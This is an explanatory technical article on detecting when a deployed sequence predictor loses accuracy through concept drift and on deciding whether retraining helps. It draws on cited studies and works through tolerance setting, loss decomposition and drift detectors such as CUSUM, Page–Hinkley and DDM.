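# Detecting when a deployed sequence predictor loses accuracy, and when updating it helps

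## What does it mean for a deployed sequence predictor to degrade?

A sequence predictor is a model that uses the events so far in a stream to predict the next event or value. Organisations use such models to predict electricity demand, the next step in a business process, or what an attacker will try next on a computer. The model learns from past data and works as long as the future resembles that past. When behaviour changes, which machine learning researchers usually call concept drift, the model's accuracy can fall even though nothing in the software has broken. The owner then needs to detect when the errors became unacceptable, a problem statisticians have long studied, and find out whether retraining or updating the model would restore its accuracy.

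### Predictors and their errors

*Tiresias* (Shen, Mariconti and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that reads the security events logged on a computer, gives a probability to every possible next event, and picks the most probable. In tests on 3.4 billion events of 4,495 kinds from a commercial intrusion prevention product, it reached a precision of up to 0.93.

In a business process, the stream is a case, such as one travel-expense claim, recorded as a list of steps. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) defines the task as predicting the label of the next step from the steps so far. Its simplest model is a table of counts that shows which step most often followed each step in the training data. On most of seven real event logs, this table matched or came close to language models with billions of parameters. Like the table, any sequence predictor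 contains a summary of what tended to follow what during the training period.

Models that forecast electricity demand predict a number instead of a label. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) studies French models that forecast demand from the calendar, the temperature, and the demand of the day before and the week before.

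For streams of discrete events, Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, write the predictor as a function from a history to a probability distribution over next events, including a special symbol for "the sequence stops here". The world has a distribution of its own, which may depend on the time $t$:

$$P_t(\text{next event} \mid \text{history})$$

Training estimates this rule as it was during the training period. A frozen model's parameters don't change after training, so it keeps using that estimate indefinitely.

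A loss function measures how wrong each prediction was. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) lists the popular ones: 0-1 loss (one for a wrong label, zero for a right one), squared error for quantities, and cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened. The loss used in training can differ from the one used in monitoring. Shen and colleagues train Tiresias on log-likelihood but monitor measures such as precision, which depend only on which predictions were right. A bounded measure is preferable for monitoring. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that logarithmic loss can be infinite, so without further assumptions we can't say how far an observed average is from the true one.

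The error stream is the sequence of a model's losses in the order they occur. The standard way to produce it is test-then-train (or prequential) evaluation, which scores each prediction before the true event is used in any update. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the cycle as predict, diagnose, update. A frozen model skips the update step, so its error stream records how well one fixed model predicts as conditions change.

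Single entries in the stream are mostly zeros and ones, so people look at averages. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, define the average loss over the whole stream and the average over a sliding window of the latest $w$ events:

$$P_e(i) = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{k=1}^{i} e_k \qquad\qquad P_w(i) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=i-w+1}^{i} e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the loss on event $k$. The choice between them has large consequences, as the numbers further down show.

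All of this requires the true outcome. Test-then-train evaluation assumes that the outcome arrives before the next case does. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet (2020), in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, find that this is false in many domains. A prediction of the next security event can be scored as soon as that event occurs, but a forecast for tomorrow can't be scored until tomorrow, and a prediction that a machine will break down may take much longer. The label delay is the time between a prediction and the outcome needed to score it.

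### What can change in the sequence

Drift is a change over time in the behaviour that generates the sequence. The probability of meeting a particular history followed by a particular event is a product of two factors, and either can move:

$$P_t(\text{history}, \text{next event}) = P_t(\text{history}) \times P_t(\text{next event} \mid \text{history})$$

Drift is real if the rule, $P_t(\text{next event} \mid \text{history})$, changes, and virtual if the only change is in how often each history occurs. Suppose a company starts to require a second signature on expense claims. "Submitted, approved" used to lead to "paid" and now leads to "approved again", so the drift is real. If the company instead receives more claims for foreign travel during conference season, but handles each one exactly as before, the drift is virtual.

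Virtual drift is mild only if the model is correct in regions where it had little or no training data, as Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*. It has a reputation for being mild because the rule that the model learned still holds. A linear model of a truly linear relation remains correct in those regions. In their simulations, random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, performed poorly there even when the true relation was linear. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The link between conditions and weather is the same, but the model had few winter conditions to learn from.

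Whether drift is real or virtual also depends on how much history the predictor uses. The 3-gram, one of the models that Bollig and colleagues test, uses only the last two events, so it gives the same forecast after AB as after AAAB. Suppose a case that starts with AB always continues with C, and a case that starts with AAAB always continues with D. If AAAB becomes more common, the rule of the process is unchanged, but D follows AB more often than before, which is real drift for the 3-gram. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, discuss a broader version of this problem, called hidden context. Their example is a temperature model that uses only dates and places, and becomes inaccurate because climate change is not among its inputs.

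Drift also differs in its course over time:

- **Sudden drift** is a switch from one behaviour to another. *Handling Concept Drift for Predictions in Business Process Mining* (2020) mentions processes whose activities someone rearranges or replaces.
- **Gradual drift** is a period in which old and new behaviour alternate, with the new gaining ground. Gama and colleagues' survey has a news reader whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes but who keeps going back for a while.
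- **Incremental drift** passes through many small intermediate steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out.
- **Recurring drift** brings back an earlier behaviour, such as holiday spending.

Papers use different terms for types of drift. Hornung and colleagues, for instance, use "gradual" for continuous change without a consistent direction. For detection, it matters that only sudden drift has a clean change point, a single moment when the behaviour or the error rate moves from one level to another. Even then, the change can occur before the official date of the event that caused it. The French lockdown of 2020 began at midday on 17 March, but Obst and colleagues start their lockdown period on the 16th because consumption had already changed.

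A single odd event is an outlier and doesn't call for adaptation. Bayram and colleagues report a proposal to exclude outliers from the definition of drift by requiring the new behaviour to last for at least two time points. That requirement is very easy to meet in a stream with thousands of events a day, and in practice the detector has to distinguish drift from noise.

### Faults and replacements that resemble drift

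A predictor's errors can rise even when the behaviour it predicts has not changed. Gama and colleagues' survey counts it as sudden drift when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one of different calibration, because the distribution of the readings changes. But the chemistry is the same, so the repair belongs in the data feed, and retraining on a broken feed can produce a worse model than the old one. The same problem can arise in security logs. The data behind Tiresias contain only events that matched a predefined signature and that no other security product had already blocked. A new set of signatures, or a second product on the same machines, could therefore change the recorded sequence even if the attackers behaved as before.

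The distinction is not always clear. Hornung and colleagues list new data collection methods and new classifications among the causes of drift in official statistics. Some of those changes are permanent, and a predictor then has to handle the new coding, whatever the change is called.

Sometimes the predictor itself has changed. A firm that rents a model over a network may be switched to a new version without notice, and its error rate will suddenly rise or fall even though the events follow the same patterns as before. An easy check is to store a few hundred old histories with the model's outputs and rerun the model on them at intervals. A frozen model without random sampling returns the same outputs every time, so a difference points to a change by the supplier or in the firm's own deployment.

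### How much error is too much

Statistics cannot settle this. Somebody has to choose a limit, preferably before the errors start to rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe two ways to set it. An absolute floor triggers a warning when, say, accuracy drops below 80%. A tolerance triggers one when the expected loss, which statisticians call the risk, exceeds its level at release by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance:

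$$R_{\text{now}} > R_{\text{release}} + \varepsilon$$

They estimate the release level from labelled data held back from training, so it has its own uncertainty. The margin can also be proportional, with $(1+\varepsilon)R_{\text{release}}$ on the right-hand side. For a model released with an error rate of 0.18, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 puts the limit at 0.23 if the margin is additive and 0.189 if it is proportional, so it helps to state which is meant.

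A harmful change is one that raises the predictor's expected loss beyond the tolerance. Any other change is benign, including one that makes the sequence easier to predict. Real and virtual drift can each be harmful or benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a case in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a model that separates the classes well continues to separate them well. A test for any change in the data would raise an alarm even though the model didn't need fixing. Real drift can be benign too. Suppose 82% of submitted claims are approved, and the other 18% used to be rejected but are now returned for correction. The rule has changed, but "approved" is still the best guess and is still right 82% of the time. The 0-1 loss therefore stays the same, while cross-entropy rises because the model gives too little probability to "returned". Whether a change is harmful therefore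 depends on the chosen loss.

The tolerance should reflect how much harm errors do. The French demand models' typical error rose from about 1% in normal times to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown. Experts had to correct the forecasts by hand, and Obst and colleagues describe the errors as expensive for producers and grid operators and as a threat to the network. Responding to alarms is also expensive. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) treat retraining or replacing a model as an extreme measure, expensive enough to justify a formal limit on false alarms. If all errors are about equally harmful, a tolerance of 0.05 means accepting up to fifty extra errors per thousand events before anyone steps in.

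Some errors often matter more than others. Besides accuracy, Weytjens and Weber report a score that gives rare steps the same weight as common ones, because a model can reach high accuracy by predicting the dominant step and failing on the rest. If fraud referrals make up 1% of all steps, a predictor that used to get every one right and now misses them all has an error rate only 0.01 higher, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. The owner needs a loss that weights such errors more heavily, or a separate error stream for the steps that matter most.

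### A worked case, and three decisions

One hypothetical example can illustrate most questions about degradation. A frozen next-event predictor has an error rate of 0.18 for 10,000 events and 0.30 after that. Its owner tolerates an increase of up to 0.05, so the limit is 0.23. The change is harmful because the predictor now makes 120 extra errors per thousand events, and the owner was prepared to accept only 50.

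Even in so plain a case the date of the harm depends on the definition. Podkopaev and Ramdas, and Zhang and colleagues after them, allow for data that keep shifting by comparing the limit with the running risk, the average expected loss since monitoring began. If monitoring began with the first event, then $n$ events after the change the running risk is

$$0.18 + 0.12 \times \frac{n}{10{,}000 + n}$$

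which passes 0.23 only after about 7,143 events. The expected average over a window of the latest 1,000 events passes it after 417. The predictor is equally bad in both calculations, but the running risk still includes 10,000 events from before the change.

The owner of this predictor has three decisions to make, each requiring different evidence. The first is whether anything has changed, since an unlucky run of errors can look like a change for a while. A detector, which is a rule that monitors the error stream and raises an alarm, addresses this question. The second is whether the change matters, which depends on the tolerance. With enough events, a rise from 0.18 to 0.19 becomes statistically beyond doubt, but it is still benign because it is within the tolerance.

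An error rate of 0.30 is not enough to decide whether an update will help. Suppose that 80% of histories are routine, with an error rate of 0.10, and 20% are unusual, with an error rate of 0.50, so the overall error rate is 0.18. If the rule for routine histories changes and the error rate on them rises to 0.25, the overall rate becomes 0.30, and retraining on recent data may well recover the loss. The overall rate also becomes 0.30 if every rule stays the same but unusual histories grow to half of the stream. Bollig and colleagues note that when a process emits A or B at random with equal probability, even an optimal model is right only half the time. If unusual histories are like that, and 0.10 is already the best possible error rate on routine ones, the overall rate in this second case will still be 0.30 after retraining.

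## Has the model aged, or has the sequence become harder to predict?

Errors can rise because the model is out of date or because the sequence has become harder to predict, and updating the model can help only with the first. If the sequence becomes easier to predict, accuracy can improve even as the model goes out of date.

### Unavoidable and excess loss

For log loss, the cross-entropy of the previous section, the two causes separate exactly. Suppose the event that comes next had true probability $P$, given the history, and the model gave it probability $Q$. The model's loss on that event is

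$$-\log Q = -\log P + \log\frac{P}{Q}$$

Averaging over the events that actually occur gives

$$\text{expected log loss} = \underbrace{H(\text{next event} \mid \text{history})}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)\big]}_{\text{excess}}$$

The model's expected loss is the entropy $H$ plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The KL divergence is the excess loss, which is zero if the model's probabilities $Q$ are right and positive otherwise. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives this identity for language models, and *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same split for data that arrive one item at a time. An update changes only $Q$, so it can reduce only the excess.

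Take a model that always gives event A probability 0.9 and event B 0.1, with losses in bits (logarithms to base 2):

| True probability of A | Log loss | Unavoidable | Excess | Error rate when guessing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as in training) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 1.103 | 0.881 | 0.222 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 3.005 | 0.469 | 2.536 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.215 | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.02 |

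If the probability of A falls to 0.70, the loss rises by 0.634 bits, and about two thirds of that increase is unavoidable. A perfect update would remove the other 0.222 bits but would not improve the error rate, because A is still the best guess. In the last row, the model's probabilities are out of date, yet its loss has more than halved.

The unavoidable error depends on the inputs the predictor has. A longer history or an additional input may lower it, because conditioning on more data never increases entropy (*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026). Not all of the excess error comes from ageing, since even a new model has some because its training data were finite and its design is imperfect.

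Nobody knows $P$ for a real stream. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimated the lowest achievable loss by fitting a curve to losses at increasing amounts of computation and taking the curve's constant term. This method doesn't help an owner who needs an answer after one week of high losses.

### A security model that improved without an update

Tiresias, a neural network that predicts a computer's next security event, is an example of how accuracy alone can mislead. Shen and colleagues collected events from about 740,000 machines a day on 27 days between November 2017 and February 2018. They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the model and 10% for testing, with different machines in each part. A good score therefore can't come from memorising one machine's habits, but the split doesn't separate the data in time. The same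 attack may hit many machines on one day, which probably helps a model tested on data from the day it was trained on.

For each test machine, the model predicted the last event from the earlier ones. Precision here is simply the share of predictions that were right. These are the results for four of the models, none of which received an update:

| Test date | Trained 1 Nov | Trained 1–7 Nov | Trained 1 Jan | Trained 3 Jan |
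|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nov | 0.815 | 0.836 | – | – |
| 16 Nov | 0.746 | 0.783 | – | – |
| 23 Nov | 0.785 | 0.788 | – | – |
| 8 Dec | 0.832 | 0.829 | – | – |
| 23 Dec | 0.899 | 0.895 | – | – |
| 8 Jan | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.914 |
| 23 Jan | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| 8 Feb | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.931 | 0.935 |
| 23 Feb | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.929 |

The model trained on 1 November lost seven points between 8 and 16 November. Five weeks later it scored higher than ever before, and on 8 February it reached 0.93.

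Shen and colleagues looked in the raw data for the cause of the December improvement. After 8 December, one of the three most common alarms, linked to an attack called DoublePulsar, became about ten times rarer. They think the most likely reason is that users installed patches, perhaps after Microsoft's monthly release on 12 December, but a change in the signatures or in the attackers' methods could have had the same effect. If the model had often been wrong where that alarm was frequent, the alarm's decline would have raised precision without any change to the model. This explanation is plausible, but the alarm's frequency alone can't confirm it. Comparing precision on that alarm and on all other events, before and after the decline, would test it.

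Comparing the November models with the January ones gives an estimate of how much the November models had aged. On 8 January, the five models trained on single days in November had an average precision of 0.898 and the three January models 0.909, so training on newer data removed about a tenth of the errors. The November models' precision had risen by eight percentage points over the previous two months, so an owner who monitored only their errors would have seen no sign of ageing.

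Shen and colleagues suggest that operators could treat a drop like the one on 16 November as a signal to retrain, but they trained no fresh model for that date, so it is unclear whether the models had aged or the day was harder to predict. The model trained on a whole week scored 0.783, between 0.023 and 0.041 above the single-day models, so at least some of their errors were avoidable. But its newest data were from 7 November, and its advantage, which disappeared a day later, may have come from seeing more rare events, the explanation Shen and colleagues favour. By 8 December the single-day models were back above 0.83, so if someone had retrained them on 17 November, the retraining would probably have been credited with a recovery that happened anyway.

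### Comparing a frozen model with a fresh one

The best remedy is to let a frozen and a fresh model predict the same events from the same histories. The unavoidable loss is then identical for both and cancels:

$$L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{fresh}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{frozen}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{fresh}})\big]$$

The owner doesn't need to know the entropy. The subtraction also works for error rates, because the best achievable error rate is the same for both models.

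Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, tested how often this comparison disagrees with a plain fall in accuracy. They built 1,010 tasks from American insurance records, each predicting whether a patient would have a certain diagnosis, procedure or abnormal laboratory result in the next three months. For each task they trained one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. The newer model's AUC was significantly higher, by more than 0.01, in 98 tasks.

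They then applied the more common rule, which compares the old model's score this year with its own score last year. It flagged 72 tasks, only 37 of which were among the 98, and missed the other 61. A model that predicted slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a new model did no better. The 2019 model for colonoscopies scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored far higher still. These counts measure how often the two rules disagree, since there is no independent record of which models were outdated. Still, the comparison with a new model is the relevant one for deciding whether to retrain.

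Text also varies in difficulty. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) say that a language model's absolute score in a given month is unreliable because some months have longer documents. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on an equal amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, then tested both on documents from 2018–2019. On their largest news collection, perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) was 21.33 for the older model and 18.38 for the control, a gap of 16%, or about 0.15 in log loss. The gap was 6% on a smaller news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts. It grew as the test documents became more recent, as expected if the older model was ageing.

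Training a control for every month takes a lot of compute. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used a single reference model instead. They trained language models on 114 monthly collections of web pages and subtracted the reference model's loss on each month from every other model's loss on that month. One model, updated monthly, had an average loss 0.011 below the reference on the month it had just learned from and 0.145 above it on later months. Subtracting the reference loss removes the difficulty that the models share, but it doesn't show how far a model is from the lowest achievable loss, because a model can beat the reference.

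An updated model may also outperform the old one for reasons unrelated to the old one's age. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six existing language models further on newer web pages and asked the old and new versions the same questions about dated news. The updated models' lead was larger for more recent events. On a score from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.043 for events after the original training cutoff, but it also averaged 0.027 for events before it. The researchers attribute the lead on earlier events mainly to older pages that reappeared in the new data, so some of the updated models' advantage came from further training on old facts.

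In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a static fraud-detection model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. A model retrained on the third period scored 0.22 in the fourth. Its 0.02 lead may reflect a better model rather than fresher data, because it was already 0.03 ahead in the first period.

Ji and colleagues and Lazaridou and colleagues also trained their fresh models on data from the test period. A model's owner can't do that on the day of an alarm, when few new events exist. The measured gap is the accuracy lost to ageing, as seen in hindsight, and an update made right after an alarm may recover less. Whether the gain would justify the update depends on a break-even rule, which is discussed with the evidence on updating.

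### Breaking the errors down

An overall error rate is an average over different kinds of history. If kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the stream and has error rate $e_k$, and primes mark the values after the change, the overall rate changes by

$$\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,e_k \;+\; \sum_k w'_k\,(e'_k - e_k)$$

The left-hand sum is the change in error rate due to a different mix of histories, and the right-hand sum is the change due to differences within each kind. In the earlier example, the error rate rose from 0.18 to 0.30. If unusual histories became more common, the whole increase is in the left-hand sum. If the rule for routine histories changed, it is all in the right-hand sum.

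This calculation needs an old error rate for every kind of history, but a new kind of history has none. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing old and new behaviour only on inputs that are common in both periods. They attribute the rest of the drop in performance to familiar but difficult cases that have become more frequent, or to cases that were rare or absent in training. They suggest giving the relevant old data more weight for the difficult cases and collecting new examples for the unfamiliar ones. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the model may need new labels or additional inputs. The method can also sort cases by outcome, which for a sequence predictor means the event that occurred.

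Lazaridou and colleagues broke their results down by type of word. Predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest, but common nouns drove the overall trend because they are so numerous. For words that had recently become frequent, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Perplexity on these newly frequent words fell from 695 at the first mention in a document to 76 at the second, provided the first was still within the text the model could see. A frozen model can thus get some new information from its input, without any update to its parameters.

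A breakdown can also show that retraining is the wrong fix. Ji and colleagues found that several models of low kidney function seemed to lose accuracy in 2018. Laboratories had switched formulas and recorded the results under different codes. When the researchers merged the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data.

Overall accuracy can also hide a decline within a subgroup. Ji and colleagues found a decline in at least one subgroup in 93.0% of their tasks, but for all patients together in only 9.7%. Anyone who checks enough small groups will find some that got worse by chance, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) has an expert set the minimum group size and minimum decline before the search. A real rise in error on one kind of event may still mean that those events have become more random, and checking this requires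 testing a newly trained model on them.

### Repeating the last event

A reference that takes much less work is a rule with nothing to learn, such as "the next event will be the same as the last one". It cannot age, so any change in its error rate must come from the stream. Weather forecasters have long used this rule, which they call persistence. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European weather centre's six-day forecasts had their lowest errors so far in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere the persistence forecast had also improved, so steadier weather had probably helped. In the northern hemisphere persistence had become worse, so the improvement there is more impressive.

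Shen and colleagues compared Tiresias with simpler models, but only on the first five days of November. A Markov chain, which predicts from the last event alone, scored between 0.52 and 0.62, and a 3-gram scored between 0.54 and 0.67, while Tiresias scored between 0.81 and 0.83. Scoring the simpler models again on 16 November and 23 December, without retraining them, would have given a rough indication of whether the stream itself had become harder and then easier to predict.

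No-change rules are just as useful for checking claims that a model has adapted successfully. Electricity, one of the most popular streams for testing adaptive methods, contains 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales, and the task is to predict whether the price goes up or down. "Down" is the right answer 58% of the time. If successive labels were independent, repeating the last one would be right 51% of the time. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) found that it is right 85.3% of the time, because prices rise and fall in long runs. Only two of the ten adaptive methods that Žliobaitė ran did better, with 88.6% and 86.7%.

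Žliobaitė also simulated a detector that raised alarms at random. After each alarm, a classifier that ignored all inputs started again from the most recent labels. With no alarms, the classifier always predicted "down" and was 58% accurate. Its accuracy rose as the alarms became more frequent, up to the 85% of the no-change rule. Frequent restarts help on this stream because they make the classifier copy the latest label, whether or not anything has changed.

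This undermines the use of accuracy gains as evidence that adaptation works. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, scored 74.2% in Žliobaitė's test. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports 81.23% for the same kind of classifier with a drift detector. But the no-change rule, which repeats the last label, scored 85.33%, so the higher score with the detector isn't good evidence of successful adaptation. The rule also scored highest on the two other popular streams in that comparison. On one of them, Poker-hand, it scores 43% on the original version and 75% on a version distributed with widely used software, so the order of the records may explain part of the apparent success of adaptive methods there.

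One way to correct for this is the Kappa-Temporal score, which measures accuracy $p$ relative to the accuracy $p_{\text{same}}$ of the no-change rule:

$$\kappa_{\text{temporal}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{same}}}{1 - p_{\text{same}}}$$

Naive Bayes with the detector scores −0.28 on Electricity, and Žliobaitė's best method scores 0.22. But the rule needs the previous true label, so it is no longer a fair comparison when labels arrive after a long delay.

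None of this proves that adaptation fails on Electricity. The classifiers in these tests predict from the current inputs and learn about earlier labels only through updates, so a frozen model that received the last label as an input might achieve some of the same gain. A sequence predictor already has the last event in its history, so it should gain less from updates in this way. Researchers still use the stream, but more carefully. *AIBL* (2026) gives no recovery times for Electricity because nobody has marked when its drifts occurred, and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) includes two simple baselines to expose unbalanced and repetitive labels in its 24 streams. A detector should also beat the same number of restarts at random times before it is credited with an improvement.

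## How does a detector turn a stream of errors into an alarm?

A detector reads the error stream one entry at a time, updates a few stored numbers and compares one of them with a threshold. A single wrong prediction is weak evidence of a change when 18% of predictions are normally wrong, so the detector has to accumulate evidence over many events. The main methods differ in how they accumulate it and in what they treat as the normal error rate. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods, including four of the main ones: CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN. A fifth main method uses Bayesian probability.

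The earlier example works for all five. A frozen predictor has an error rate of 0.18 for 10,000 events and 0.30 after that, and its owner has set the limit at 0.23. The delays below assume that errors arrive at exactly these rates, which keeps the arithmetic short. In a real stream, chance could easily move an alarm a hundred events earlier or later.

### CUSUM

The simplest detector would judge each event separately. Xie, Zou and colleagues describe such a method, the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021). They point out that it loses information by ignoring the past. On a stream of zeros and ones, it would raise an alarm either at every error or never, so it is useless unless the owner groups events into batches.

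The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It gives each event a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the event would be at the changed error rate than at the old one:

$$\ell(\text{error}) = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.18} = 0.511 \qquad\qquad \ell(\text{correct}) = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.82} = -0.158$$

The detector adds up the scores but never lets the sum fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $b$:

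$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(e_n)\big), \qquad \text{alarm when } W_n \ge b$$

Suppose the sum is at zero and the next five predictions are wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. The sum goes to 0.511, 0.353, 0.194, 0.705 and 1.216. Eight correct predictions in a row would then bring it back to zero.

At an error rate of 0.18, the scores average −0.038 per event, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 0.30, they average +0.042, so the sum climbs. Without the reset, the sum would be about −378 after 10,000 events at the lower error rate, and would then need about 8,900 events at the higher rate just to get back to zero.

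The threshold determines how often the detector raises false alarms. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Page judged a scheme by two averages: the time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the time to detection when the change is present from the start. Xie and colleagues set the threshold at the natural logarithm of the desired average time to a false alarm, called the average run length. For a run length of 10,000 events, the threshold is 9.21, which the sum in the example reaches 217 events after the change. This rule is cautious, since by a standard approximation the average run length at these error rates is about 350,000 events. A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues with a small shift at observation 500, a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations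 later, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112.

CUSUM needs almost no memory because it stores only the current sum and the time the sum was last zero. But the owner has to supply both error rates, and a wrong baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If the predictor's true error rate at release was 0.20 instead of the assumed 0.18, the average run length before a false alarm drops from about 350,000 events to about 26,000.

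The choice of rates also determines the error rate above which the sum rises on average. With these scores it is 0.2365, which happens to be close to the owner's limit of 0.23. The detector can still raise an alarm at error rates the owner accepts, because CUSUM in this form tests for a change from 0.18, whether or not the change is harmful. If the error rate moved to exactly 0.23, the sum would drift down so slowly that chance would carry it over the threshold after about 1,600 events on average.

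An owner who wants alarms only for harmful changes can use 0.23 as the lower rate in the formula. An error then adds 0.266 and a correct prediction subtracts 0.095. With the same threshold, the alarm in the example comes after 709 events, more than three times as late. The owner could instead keep the fast detector and check its alarms. Bayram and colleagues describe hierarchical detectors, in which one layer gives a warning and another confirms or rejects it. The second layer could estimate the error rate since the change and compare it with 0.23, preferably using events that arrive after the alarm, because the events that triggered it are likely to contain more errors than average.

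The scores also assume that errors are independent. An unusual case in a business process can produce several wrong predictions in a row, and CUSUM counts each one as separate evidence. A threshold that would be safe if errors were independent can then give frequent false alarms, so the detector is worth testing on a long stretch of past errors before relying on it.

### Page–Hinkley

The Page–Hinkley test is a version of CUSUM for a shift in the mean. It needs no probability model, so it also works on numerical losses such as the percentage errors of the French demand forecasts. Each event contributes its loss minus the average loss so far, $\bar e_k$, minus a margin $d$. The detector compares the running total with its lowest value to date:

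$$m_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (e_k - \bar e_k - d), \qquad \text{alarm when } m_n - \min_{k \le n} m_k > h$$

Comparing the total with its past minimum has the same effect as resetting it at zero. The CUSUM scores above equal $0.669 \times (e_n - 0.2365)$, so Page–Hinkley would raise the same alarms with a fixed baseline of 0.18, a margin of 0.0565 and a threshold of 13.8.

Page–Hinkley raises its alarm 201 events after the change, using the same threshold of 13.8 and a margin of 0.05 to match the owner's tolerance. It stores only the number of events, their average, the total and the minimum.

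The test's weakness is that its baseline is an average that includes the latest errors, so a slow rise in the error rate also raises the baseline. If the error rate climbs steadily from 0.18, starting the day monitoring begins, the average climbs half as fast. The total then starts to rise only when the error rate has reached 0.28, well beyond the limit of 0.23. A fixed baseline, estimated from held-out data at release, avoids this problem.

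The average also reacts slowly to new errors once it covers a long history. In their article on evaluating stream learners, Gama and colleagues ran Page–Hinkley on averages that gradually give old errors less weight. This shortened the detection delay but risked more false alarms.

### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, published the drift detection method (DDM) in 2004. It needs neither a baseline nor an expected new error rate from the owner. After each event $i$ it calculates the error rate since the start, $p_i$, and the standard deviation of that estimate:

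$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. There are two levels:

$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{alarm: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$$

The method starts storing incoming examples at the warning, and at the alarm it trains a new model only on those examples. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as false.

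In the running example, $p_{\min}$ is 0.18 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.0038 after 10,000 events, so the warning level is 0.1877 and the alarm level is 0.1915. Both are close to 0.18, but $p_i$ moves slowly because it is an average over the whole history. The warning comes 334 events after the change and the alarm after 691.

A long quiet history makes DDM slower:

| Quiet events before the change | Events from change to alarm |
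|---|---|
| 1,000 | 265 |
| 10,000 | 691 |
| 100,000 | 2,072 |

The delay before an alarm grows roughly with the square root of the history, so a predictor that has worked well for years gets the slowest alarm. With ten times as much history, the standard deviation is about three times smaller, so a smaller rise in the average triggers the alarm, but each new event has only a tenth of its former weight in that average. The owner can restart the averages at intervals, but they are noisy shortly after a restart, and a lucky run can set the minimum too low. The normal approximation behind the method needs more than 30 examples for the same reason.

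The tests by Gama and colleagues could not have revealed this weakness. In their eight artificial streams, the rule changed every 1,000 examples, so the method never accumulated a long history before a change. They also ran it on census data collected at a single time, and it correctly raised no alarm.

DDM treats a significant rise in a learner's error rate as a sign of change, because the rate should fall as the learner sees more examples from an unchanged source. A frozen predictor doesn't keep learning, so its error rate on an unchanged source should stay level, and the lowest value recorded is partly due to chance.

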